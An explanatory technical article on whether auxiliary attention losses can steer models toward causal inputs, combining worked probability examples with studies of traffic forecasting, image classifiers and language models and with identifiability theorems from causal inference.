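# Supervising attention with causal and contrastive losses: what they can and cannot guarantee about learned influence

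## What attention weights, influence and co-occurrence are

Attention is an operation in a neural network that combines information from several inputs into a weighted average. The network computes new weights for each case, and they sum to one, so each weight is one input's share of the average. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention in every layer, and engineers also build it into models that forecast traffic or classify the nodes of a graph. Because the weights are easy to inspect, people often read them as a record of what the network relied on.

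Attention weights result from training, in which a network adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Training can produce any pattern of weights that lowers the loss. Suppose two cars in neighbouring lanes brake for the same pedestrian, and a model has to predict when the first car will brake. In recorded traffic, the second car's braking is a very good predictor of the first car's, even though the first driver is stopping for the pedestrian, so the model may put most of its attention on the second car. To prevent this, many developers add a term to the loss that is meant to move attention onto the important inputs. What this term can achieve depends on what "important" means, and researchers use the word for several different quantities.

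### One attention layer

The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Each input reaches the layer as a vector, a list of numbers. Learned matrices turn these vectors into a query q for the position that gathers information, and into a key k and a value v for each position that offers some. The layer scores every input by multiplying the query with that input's key, converts the scores into weights with a function named softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

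$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. Dividing the scores by its square root keeps them moderate. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes and learning stalls.

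Suppose the query belongs to the first car, and the scores are 2 for the second car, 1 for the pedestrian and 0 for a parked van. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The layer's output is 67% of the second car's value vector plus 24% of the pedestrian's plus 9% of the van's. Any increase in the pedestrian's weight reduces the combined weight of the other two. Nothing in the formula refers to causes. A score is high when a learned query and key line up, and under ordinary training only the prediction loss shapes them.

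The original transformer ran eight such operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer and had six layers in its encoder, so a real model has many weights per input. Graph attention networks, whose inputs are the neighbours of a node in a graph, instead compute the score by joining the features of the two nodes and multiplying the result by a learned vector. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network*, describe that score as indicating a neighbour's "relational importance". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, noted a similar practice in language processing, where authors often present attention weights, at least implicitly, as the relative importance of the inputs.

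### Weight, model influence and real-world influence

The attention weight of the second car is the 67% just computed, and it describes one step inside the network.

Model influence is how much the model's output changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. One can measure the second car's influence by deleting it from the model's input, leaving the pedestrian in place, and comparing the forecasts made with and without the car. Jain and Wallace did the equivalent with text by leaving out one word at a time. Weight and model influence can differ because an input with a large weight may have a value vector that hardly affects the later layers.

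Real-world influence is how much the predicted quantity itself would change if the thing an input describes were different. For example, two cars brake for a pedestrian, and a model predicts the movement of the first. If both drivers could see the pedestrian, the first would have braked even if the second had driven on, so the second car's real-world influence is zero. If a parked van hid the pedestrian from the first driver, the second car's brake lights may have been her only warning, and its influence is large. A recording of the two cars' movements could look much the same in both cases.

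*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a robustness benchmark for traffic forecasting, expresses the distinction with two functions. The function f is the true relation between a traffic scene and the path a car then takes, and f̂ is the trained model. Deleting a road user is a non-causal change if f gives the same path before and after. The model is robust if f̂ also gives the same forecast under every such change. Roelofs and colleagues point out that removing one road user at a time, as earlier work did, can miss causes. When two pedestrians block a car's way, removing either one leaves the car waiting, so each scores zero even though together they are the whole reason for the stop. Partly for this reason, they had people label the causes.

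A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how those inputs are related outside the computer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) based their argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* on this point. In their example, a model has two inputs but returns only the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and in the data the inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Shapley values, a common importance score, average how much revealing each input changes the expected output, over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. If revealing x₂ = 1 means observing it in the data, the expected output rises from ½ to 1, because x₁ must also be 1, and the second input gets a score of ¼. If revealing it means setting x₂ to 1 and drawing x₁ from its usual distribution, the expected output stays at ½ and the score is 0. Janzing and colleagues concluded that setting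 the input is correct and observing it is a mistake.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that setting inputs separately tests the model on combinations that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores when inputs are strongly correlated. An example would be a scene in which one car brakes hard for a pedestrian while the car next to it drives through at full speed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether to set inputs separately depends on what the score will be used for. Model influence, as defined above, requires setting inputs, but the objection still matters because a large measured influence may reflect how the model behaves on scenes that never occur on real roads.

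Co-occurrence is easy to mistake for influence of either kind. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 19 million driving scenarios and scored pairs of cars by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one car's future path reduces uncertainty about the other's. The high-scoring pairs included cars that were really interacting, such as one yielding to another in a turn, but also cars slowing down in parallel lanes because a traffic light had changed. Tolstaya and colleagues say that their model cannot tell correlation from causation in the traffic-light case. Mutual information cannot do so by itself, because it is the same between A and B as between B and A, while influence has a direction.

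The second car in that pair is a correlate, an input that varies with the predicted quantity in the training data without causing it. Many authors call this a "spurious feature". *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) objects to the term because the label causes some of these features, so their correlation with it is not spurious.

### Causal graphs, interventions and auxiliary losses

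A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) define the graph by a set of equations. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and independent noise. In the traffic scene, arrows run from the pedestrian to each of the two cars. The pedestrian is therefore a common cause, which makes its effects vary together even with no arrow between them.

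An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. It replaces the equation for X and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow into X (*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, 2026). Observational data record the values that variables take without interventions.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the difference with a dashboard. A network learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its camera view includes an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network fits the recordings well by braking when the light is on, and then drives badly, because on the road the light comes on only after the network itself has braked. With the dashboard covered, an identical network learns to brake for the pedestrian. More information has made the driving worse. *Why Online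 Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the same case in probabilities. P(brake | light on) is close to 1. P(brake | do(light on)) equals plain P(brake), which is far lower, because switching on the bulb by hand does not make anybody brake.

An auxiliary loss is a term added to the ordinary prediction loss during training:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{added}}$$

The number λ sets how much the added term counts. Tolstaya and colleagues used a term, unrelated to attention, that penalises forecasts in which two cars occupy the same place at the same time. This adds a physical constraint that is not in the prediction loss. The term may also conflict with the prediction loss, and Wang and colleagues warn that regularising attention through a separate task can divert training from the original goal.

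### The two-input example

A case with two inputs makes it possible to work everything out exactly. C is a fair coin with the values +1 and −1. The label Y, which the model has to predict, equals C with probability 0.9. The second input, S, depends on Y alone and equals it with probability 0.95. The causal graph is C → Y → S, so C causes the label and S is an effect of it, like the light on the dashboard. (The second car is an effect of a common cause instead, but its real-world influence on the first car is just as absent.)

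In training, a model that always outputs the value of S is right 95% of the time, and one that always outputs the value of C is right 90% of the time. If we intervene on S by setting it with a coin toss, we cut the arrow from Y to S, and the first model's accuracy falls to 50%. The second model's accuracy stays at 90% because the equation that produces Y from C has not changed. A shifted test is a test like this one, which changes or breaks the link between correlate and label.

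A model with both inputs could in principle weigh them against each other. Given Y, the two inputs are independent, so their evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that Y is +1:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=+1 \mid C,S)}{P(Y=-1 \mid C,S)} = C \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + S \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.20\,C + 2.94\,S$$

Since 2.94 exceeds 2.20, the best predictor follows S whenever the inputs disagree. They disagree in 14% of cases, and S is right in 68% of those. C affects only the prediction's confidence, not its label. Training usually minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. This loss rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Each rule in the table gives the probabilities that are correct for the training data.

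| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with S at random | Log loss in training | Log loss with S at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow C | 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Follow S | 95% | 50% | 0.199 | 1.523 |
| Combine both | 95% | 50% | 0.119 | 0.790 |

When S is random, the predictor that is best on the training data does worse than a model that gives every case even odds, which has a log loss of 0.693.

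Arjovsky and colleagues used a continuous example with the same structure, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. When the noise variance is 10 in the equations for X₁ and Y and 1 in the equation for X₂, the best linear predictor of Y from both inputs has a coefficient of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂. They also trained networks on images of digits whose colour agreed with the label more often than the digit's shape did. Accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in a test that reversed the link between colour and label.

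Attention weight, model influence and real-world influence differ in the two-input case. A single attention layer that scales both inputs by 5.14 reproduces the best predictor with an attention weight of 57% on S and 43% on C. Model influence is the change in the predicted probability of Y = +1 when one input is flipped and the other is held fixed, which is 0.67 for S and 0.32 for C. In the real world, setting C to +1 instead of −1 raises the true probability that Y is +1 from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas setting S has no effect.

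This layer decides by C only if the weight on C exceeds one half. Moving to equal weights raises log loss only slightly, from 0.119 at the optimum to 0.128, but training accuracy drops from 95% to 90% once the layer decides by C. A weak auxiliary loss could be enough to cause this change if it favored C. The training data do not label either input as the cause, and a world in which S causes Y could have produced the same records. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes causal learning as combining data with assumptions that the statistical description of a system does not contain. Which added loss would make the model attend to C, and what information would that loss require?

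## How far trained models rely on inputs that merely accompany the cause

An added loss is only worth using if ordinary training leaves models dependent on inputs that merely accompany the cause. Researchers have looked for this dependence in traffic forecasting, image classification and language models, but have measured different things. A few recorded attention weights. Others changed an input and compared the outputs, which measures that input's influence on the model. Most recorded accuracy, which can stay level on average while many individual answers change.

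The dashboard light that de Haan and colleagues described in 2019 is an early example of how reliance on a correlate can make a driving network fail on the road. It does not show how common the problem is in larger models trained on real data.

### Traffic forecasting

Roelofs and colleagues built their benchmark from recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the Waymo car's driving. Their instructions were to include doubtful cases, because a missed cause would spoil the test and a false one would do little harm. A road user counted as a cause if at least one person marked it, and 24% of the causes had only one vote. Even under this generous rule, only 13% of the road users in an average scene counted as causes.

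The researchers then deleted road users from the input of trained forecasting models. A model's forecasts should stay the same when only non-causal road users are deleted. Each model outputs six possible paths, and its error is the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest of the six. The table gives the results for three models trained to forecast only the Waymo car.

| Model | Error, full scene | Error, all non-causal road users deleted | Average change per scene, up or down |
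|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 (37.5% of the original error) |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 (26.8%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 (25.7%) |

The average error hardly changed, because the deletions improved the forecast in many scenes and worsened it in others. With MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes. In most scenes the error changed very little, but in a small number it changed by more than a metre, and by up to eight metres.

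These figures measure accuracy. To measure model influence, Roelofs and colleagues drew the forecast paths from before and after the deletion on a grid of half-metre squares and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. This comparison does not need the true path. Deleting all non-causal road users changed the forecasts far more than deleting a few, which agrees with the accuracy results. The researchers did not measure attention weights, but they guessed that one version of SceneTransformer was less robust because forecasting all road users jointly made it pay more attention to non-causal ones.

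The effect of deleting non-causal road users depends heavily on how many are deleted. Averaged over the models, deleting all of them changed the error by 0.131 metres, deleting only as many as there were causes in the scene changed it by 0.051, and deleting the causes themselves changed it by 0.145. Individual causes therefore had much more influence than individual non-causal road users. The full deletion has a large effect because it empties most of the scene. Such empty scenes may be rare in the training data, so part of the change could be a reaction to unfamiliar input. Roelofs and colleagues offer this explanation alongside three others. The models may have overfitted to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, and the models that overfitted more were also more sensitive to deletions. They may also infer where the road runs from the other cars, although the input includes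 a detailed map. After some deletions, the forecast paths broke the rules of the road. Finally, deletions can change which manoeuvres, such as turning or driving straight on, a model includes among its six paths, and this caused some of the largest failures.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, found two faults in the benchmark. First, it leaves out indirect causes. The instructions asked people to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue, even though braking at the front would eventually affect the Waymo car. Second, people judged the road users individually, but the test deletes the unmarked ones together. In simulations, removing more than two individually non-causal neighbours often changed a pedestrian's path, so a model that changes its forecast after such a deletion may be right.

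They therefore built a test with known effects. A simulator moves pedestrians through an open area, and rerunning a scene without one of them gives the exact change in another's path. The researchers compared this change with the change in a model's forecast. Across six sets of results for recent models, the average gap between the two was 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal neighbours, 0.330 to 0.723 for direct causes and 0.354 to 0.724 for indirect causes. For comparison, the models' ordinary forecasting error was 0.237 to 0.329. Removing a single non-causal neighbour changed the forecasts little, and the models' main fault was that removing a cause did not change them enough. AutoBots, which the researchers examined most closely, severely underestimated indirect effects.

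This result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that ignored all its neighbours would also have a tiny gap for the non-causal ones. The simulated scenes also contained few bystanders. On average, about eight of thirteen pedestrians were direct causes and only one or two had no effect, whereas in Waymo's recordings the great majority had no effect. Still, the two studies are compatible. Rahimi and colleagues removed one pedestrian at a time, while Roelofs and colleagues removed most of the scene, and bystanders who have little influence individually can have a lot together.

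### Images

For image classifiers, the usual evidence is an attribution map, which uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each region of a picture contributed to the output. These estimates are not attention weights, although researchers often say that the network "attends" to the high-scoring regions. Attribution maps can be computed even for networks that have no attention layers.

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, computed such maps for two datasets in which they knew which part of the picture determines the label. In Waterbirds, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In Dominoes, each picture combines a photograph of an object, such as a truck, with a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is only correlated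 with it. After ordinary training, the bird scored higher on average than the background in Waterbirds, but the digit scored higher than the photograph in Dominoes. Both tendencies were strongest in the pictures with the lowest loss.

The researchers also covered pixels gradually, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and recorded the loss. They expected the loss to stay low until the mask reached the region the network needed, then rise steeply. They illustrated this with an image of a truck from Dominoes, where the network relied on the digit, and an image of a dog from a third dataset, MetaShift, where it relied on the dog. These are only two examples, but covering pixels tests their influence on the prediction more directly than a map does.

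The Waterbirds result contradicts the assumption behind MaskTune, an earlier method that treats high-scoring regions as spurious and hides them during further training. On Waterbirds, MaskTune would tend to hide the bird. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues instead cut pictures into high-scoring and low-scoring parts, combine parts from pictures with different labels, and retrain the network's last layer on the composites. To label a composite correctly, they have to know which part is the cause. The scores don't show this, so they try both assumptions and keep the one that performs better on validation data.

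### Language models

The usual test for a language model adds irrelevant text to the question. If the model's answer changes, the added text has influenced the model even though it has no effect on the right answer. This test measures reliance on correlates imperfectly, because the added text did not accompany the answers in training. The Spurious Token Game, a synthetic benchmark, deliberately includes a token that correlates with the answer but does not cause it.

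Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of invented words before benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts, and compared how often the model was right. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last two columns exclude the change the researchers would expect from random sampling alone.

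| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

As in the traffic tests, gains and losses largely cancelled out. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were uncorrelated on average with the changes in another, so the researchers could not trace them to a property of the questions. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. The models in the table answered without step-by-step reasoning, except gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which used its lowest reasoning setting. Low reasoning effort greatly reduced the changes in gpt-5.4, but going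 from medium to high did not further reduce the losses on the worst-hit tenth.

Misleading text lowers models' scores more than meaningless text does. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories or "hard negatives" to the questions of eleven datasets. Hard negatives are passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chats and 48.0 with hard negatives. For gpt-oss-120b, the corresponding scores were 72.0, 61.1, 54.9 and 50.2. These models are older than those of Zhang and colleagues, and the size of the drops depends partly on the averaging method. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can reduce sharply. Their largest reported drop, 81% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B,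 is about 45% with the arithmetic mean.

The paper's claim that random text alone can cause "misalignment" also needs correcting. The paper cites score drops on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1-0528. But its results table shows that hard negatives caused both drops, and that with random documents the models scored 90.0% and 87.0%.

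In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) found much less distraction. They gave sixteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a chain of four rules of the form "if A then B", mixed with up to 128 rules about unrelated, randomly named items. Most models remained accurate with 32 irrelevant rules and some with 128, though deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% at 64 rules. With 20 trials per condition, that result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 43% to 82%. The correct answer was always "True", so a model could score perfectly by giving that answer every time, and high accuracy therefore does not prove that the irrelevant rules had no influence.

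Only two of these studies looked at attention. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added, and found that the model put more attention on the added text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, and a confusing problem might produce both the extra attention and the error.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) intervened inside five older models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 XL. In their running example, the model should complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowers the logit of "Berlin", the raw score that the model converts into a probability, by 1.1. The heads that normally pick out the answer from a text put little attention on unrelated sentences like this one. Blocking attention from the final position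 to the added text across all the middle layers recovered almost none of the drop, at most 0.17 logits. But replacing the outputs of the same heads with outputs from a run without the added text recovered 41% to 90% of it. The irrelevant sentence had already altered the information at other positions, and the heads picked up its effects from there. An attention loss that acted only on the direct weights from the final position to the added text would therefore have had little to correct.

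Attention did matter in about ten other heads per model. These heads moved some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. Their support for the right answer weakened mainly because they passed on less from the question, as one would expect when attention weights must sum to one. Blocking their attention to the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text.

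### Why ordinary training rewards correlates

Correlates can simply be more predictive. In the two-input example, S agrees with the label 95% of the time and the cause C only 90%, so minimising the loss means relying more on S. But a correlate gains influence even when it is much weaker than the cause. If S agreed with the label only 60% of the time, the best predictor would be

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=+1 \mid C,S)}{P(Y=-1 \mid C,S)} \approx 2.20\,C + 0.41\,S$$

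The coefficient of S reaches zero only when S agrees with the label exactly half the time. The predicted label now always follows C, and S only adjusts the confidence. Including S lowers the log loss from 0.325 to 0.318 in training, but raises it to 0.333 if S becomes random. Ordinary training should therefore give correlates some influence, which does little harm when they are weak.

Correlates can also be easier to learn. Suppose a model computes the log-odds as w_C C + w_S S, starts with both coefficients at zero, and p is the probability it gives to the true label. As long as w_C is zero, the gradient that pushes it upwards has the size

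$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_C}\right| = 0.8 \times \text{average of } (1-p)$$

where 0.8 is the difference between how often C agrees and disagrees with the label (0.9 − 0.1). At the start, p is ½ in every case and the gradient is 0.40. Now let S agree with the label 95% of the time, as in the original example, and let the model learn it first. The average of 1 − p falls to 0.095 and the gradient to 0.076, about a fifth of its initial size. Learning the easy input has removed most of the pressure to learn the other one. A model this simple would still get there with enough training. A deep network that needs many steps to recognise trucks, but few to recognise digits, may stop well short.

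Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues explain their opposite results on Dominoes and Waterbirds by arguing that the network learns to use the digit in Dominoes because it is easy to recognise. The background in Waterbirds is easy to recognise too, but it disagrees with the label in some of the pictures, which can make the bird the better predictor over the whole dataset. The two datasets differ in many other respects, so the comparison is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others.

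For language models, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) proposes a causal graph of how reasoning problems arise. In this graph, a problem's wording depends on its logical structure and the events it mentions, but only the structure determines the answer. If the training texts combine certain events with certain structures more often than others, the events become informative about the answer. For example, a model may have learned to connect getting lung cancer with continuing to smoke, and this connection may then affect its answer to a logic problem in which the two are unrelated. The graph is an assumption, but Gui and Ji also tested a remedy based on it. They replaced the events with random capital letters and fine-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters on 100 such examples. On reasoning tests with changed events, these models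 were more accurate than conventionally fine-tuned models. This suggests that the events had affected the answers, though the comparison does not measure influence directly.

### The cost of dropping a correlate

A correlate improves accuracy as long as conditions stay the same. In the two-input example, dropping the correlate and using only C lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Models for visual question answering similarly benefit from language priors, which let them guess from the wording of the question without using the picture, as long as the test questions resemble the training questions.

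Real forecasting models show smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. Deleting the non-causal road users raised the average error by 2% to 8% in all six versions that Roelofs and colleagues tested. The researchers also retrained a version of MultiPath++ while randomly dropping a tenth of the road users whose paths it did not have to predict. This made the model less sensitive to the deletion of non-causal road users (the average change per scene fell from 0.226 to 0.209), but its error on complete scenes rose from 0.900 to 0.948. Random dropping also removes some causes, so the lost correlates may not explain all of this increase. When the researchers dropped only stationary road users, which are less likely to be causes, sensitivity fell further, to 0.183, and the error on complete scenes fell to 0.819, below the original 0.900.

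In language models, removing the influence of surrounding text can also remove useful information. Kukreja and colleagues' intervention on the middle layers eliminated 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that states the answer. Even a sentence about something else can help. "The capital of France is Paris" raises the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8 despite containing no evidence about Germany, probably because it shows what kind of answer is required.

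Models in all three fields respond to inputs that have no bearing on the right answer, so some reliance on such inputs appears to be general. The amount varies, even between models of similar accuracy. Models rely almost not at all on a single bystander in a simulated crowd, while one network relies more on a digit than on the object it is supposed to recognise. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's most influential input is a correlate, or that it is a cause. For example, a loss that always moved attention away from the strongest input would help in Dominoes but do harm in Waterbirds.

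## Why observational data cannot settle which input is the cause

A loss that moves attention onto causes requires a way to distinguish causes from correlates. The training records in the two-input example are not enough to do this, because they fit more than one causal graph, and which input is the cause depends on the graph.

### Two worlds with the same records

The forward world is the example's graph, C → Y → S. In the reversed world, S → Y → C, S is the fair coin, Y equals S with probability 0.95, and C equals Y with probability 0.9. Both could describe traffic. In the forward world, a pedestrian steps out (C), which makes the driver brake (Y), which turns on a dashboard light (S). In the reversed world, the light is a warning that makes the driver brake, and the pedestrian steps out because the car is stopping.

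The two worlds give every combination of values the same probability:

$$\underbrace{P(c)\,P(y\mid c)\,P(s\mid y)}_{\text{forward}} \;=\; P(c,y,s) \;=\; \underbrace{P(s)\,P(y\mid s)\,P(c\mid y)}_{\text{reversed}}$$

Each variable takes either value half the time, so Bayes' rule gives P(y | c) = P(c | y) and P(s | y) = P(y | s). Both products therefore equal ½ times 0.9 if C and Y agree or 0.1 if they differ, times 0.95 if S and Y agree or 0.05 if they differ. For instance, C = +1, Y = +1, S = −1 has probability ½ × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225 in both worlds.

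The difference appears only when somebody intervenes. Setting C affects the label only in the forward world, and setting S affects it only in the reversed world, where setting S to +1 makes Y = +1 with probability 0.95.

The same records are equally likely in both worlds, so any auxiliary loss that depends only on the recorded cases and the network has the same expected value in both for every setting of the network's parameters. Its gradients are also the same, so training produces the same networks with the same probabilities. If training produces a network that relies on C with probability p and otherwise one that relies on S, it finds the cause with probability p in the forward world and 1 − p in the reversed world. These probabilities cannot both exceed one half. A loss that favours C, for example by favouring the weaker predictor, also favours C in the reversed world, where C is the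 correlate.

Reversing the world also reverses which model does better on a shifted test. In the reversed world, the test sets C by coin toss, so a model that follows C falls to 50% accuracy, while a model that follows S stays at 95%.

Ordinary training does sometimes find the cause. In Waterbirds, the better predictor may have happened to be the cause. In other cases, the right choice may come from the network's architecture, the order in which it learns things, or pretraining on other data. Developers can also add information without noticing. If they try ten losses and keep the one that scores best on a shifted test, they have used information from the test about which link is unreliable.

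### Which graphs the records leave open

Observational data cannot distinguish two causal graphs that can produce exactly the same probability distributions. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that two graphs are equivalent in this sense exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders, which here means variables where arrows meet from two others that are not themselves linked. Researchers now call such graphs Markov equivalent.

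The chain C → Y → S, its reversal, and the fork C ← Y → S, in which Y causes both inputs, all have the same links and no collider. In the graph C → Y ← S, Y is a collider. C and S would then be independent, so they would agree in half of all cases. They agree in 86%, which rules this graph out unless a hidden variable influences both C and S. The table shows what interventions would do in four worlds that all match the example's records exactly.

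| Causal graph | P(Y = +1) after setting C to +1 | P(Y = +1) after setting S to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| C → Y → S | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| S → Y → C | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C ← Y → S | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C → Y ← S, with a hidden cause of both C and S | 0.66 | 0.84 |

If both inputs were causes, as in the bottom row, the ordinary best predictor would already weigh them correctly, and a loss that moved attention from S to C would make the model worse. This world matches the records only if its probabilities happen to balance so that C and S are independent once Y is known. Researchers usually exclude such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph. Verma and Pearl cite work by Spirtes and colleagues showing that, under reasonable conditions, such coincidences have probability zero. Faithfulness does not rule out the two chains or the fork.

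The theorem applies to graphs without loops in which every variable is observed. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) explains that conditional independences also cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs with hidden common causes or with loops, at least in linear models.

Adding a third input sometimes makes it possible to tell the cause from the correlate. Suppose the records also include D, another cause of the label Y that is independent of C. Once Y is known, C and D become dependent: if the driver braked and no pedestrian was there, something else probably made her brake. Under faithfulness, this pattern means that arrows from C and D meet at Y. C and S, however, are independent once Y is known, so arrows from C and S cannot meet at Y, and the link between Y and S must run from Y to S. If hidden common causes are possible, S must still be an effect of Y,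 but C and D might only share hidden causes with Y. A loss could exploit such patterns, but only by testing for independence among the inputs and the label, which the prediction loss does not do.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Markov equivalence is a relation between graphs. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares complete causal models, including their equations and the probabilities of their hidden variables. Following Judea Pearl, it distinguishes three layers of questions: what one would observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A layer collapses to the one below if every model that agrees with the true model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one.

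For every causal model, there is another with the same observational probabilities but different results under intervention. When the variables depend on each other at all, Bareinboim and colleagues construct the second model by letting one hidden variable determine all the others. In the two-input example, this variable would have eight values, one for each combination of C, Y and S, with the probabilities given above. C, Y and S would each copy their value from it, so setting either input by hand would leave Y at 50/50. The full theorem covers all three layers (observations, interventions and counterfactuals) and holds for "almost" every model, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. The exceptions concern only the step from interventions to counterfactuals.

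The theorem assumes only that the mechanisms can be ordered in time, so that there are no causal loops, and it places no restriction on the equations. Because it covers this unrestricted case, it does not rule out causal conclusions from observational data when somebody supplies a restriction, as Bareinboim and colleagues emphasise. For example, someone who knows that the graph is C → Y → S can work out both answers from the records. Setting C to +1 gives the same 0.9 as observing it, and setting S does not change Y.

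A bigger network or more data cannot replace that knowledge. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) cites a result by Xia and colleagues that even arbitrarily expressive networks cannot, in general, recover the effects of interventions from observational data. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much can be missing. In one family of systems with n variables, a description of constant length can answer every observational question, but answering every interventional question takes a number of bits that grows with n². This family is a worst case, so it shows that predictive training need not teach the effects of interventions, but not how much is missing in a typical system.

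### Causes that a network must first extract

So far, C and S have been separate inputs, but a network given a photograph receives pixels and has to form something like "bird" and "background" before it can attend to either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether a network can find such factors from unlabelled data. They call a representation disentangled if a change in one real factor changes only one part of the representation.

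Two factors are enough to see the difficulty. Let z₁ describe the bird and z₂ the background, and let them be independent with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now mix them:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, and z₁ and z₂ can be calculated from them. A process that starts from u₁ and u₂ can therefore produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. A representation that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes u₁ with u₂, and we cannot tell from the pictures which pair is real. Locatello and colleagues proved that whenever there are two or more continuous, independent factors, there are infinitely many such replacements. They expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it.

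Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods that each add a term to the loss. The added terms largely succeeded in removing correlations between the parts of the sampled representation. Yet the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more for disentanglement than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. Optimizing an auxiliary loss can thus succeed without producing the property its designers wanted. Real data may have structure that helps, as the researchers acknowledge, but then the method has to contain an assumption that matches that structure.

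The theorem applies to networks trained only on pictures. A classifier is also trained on labels, which favors features that predict them. This narrows down the factors, but the best predictor of the label can still mix the cause with a correlate, as 2.20 C + 2.94 S does in the two-input example.

### Time order and hidden common causes

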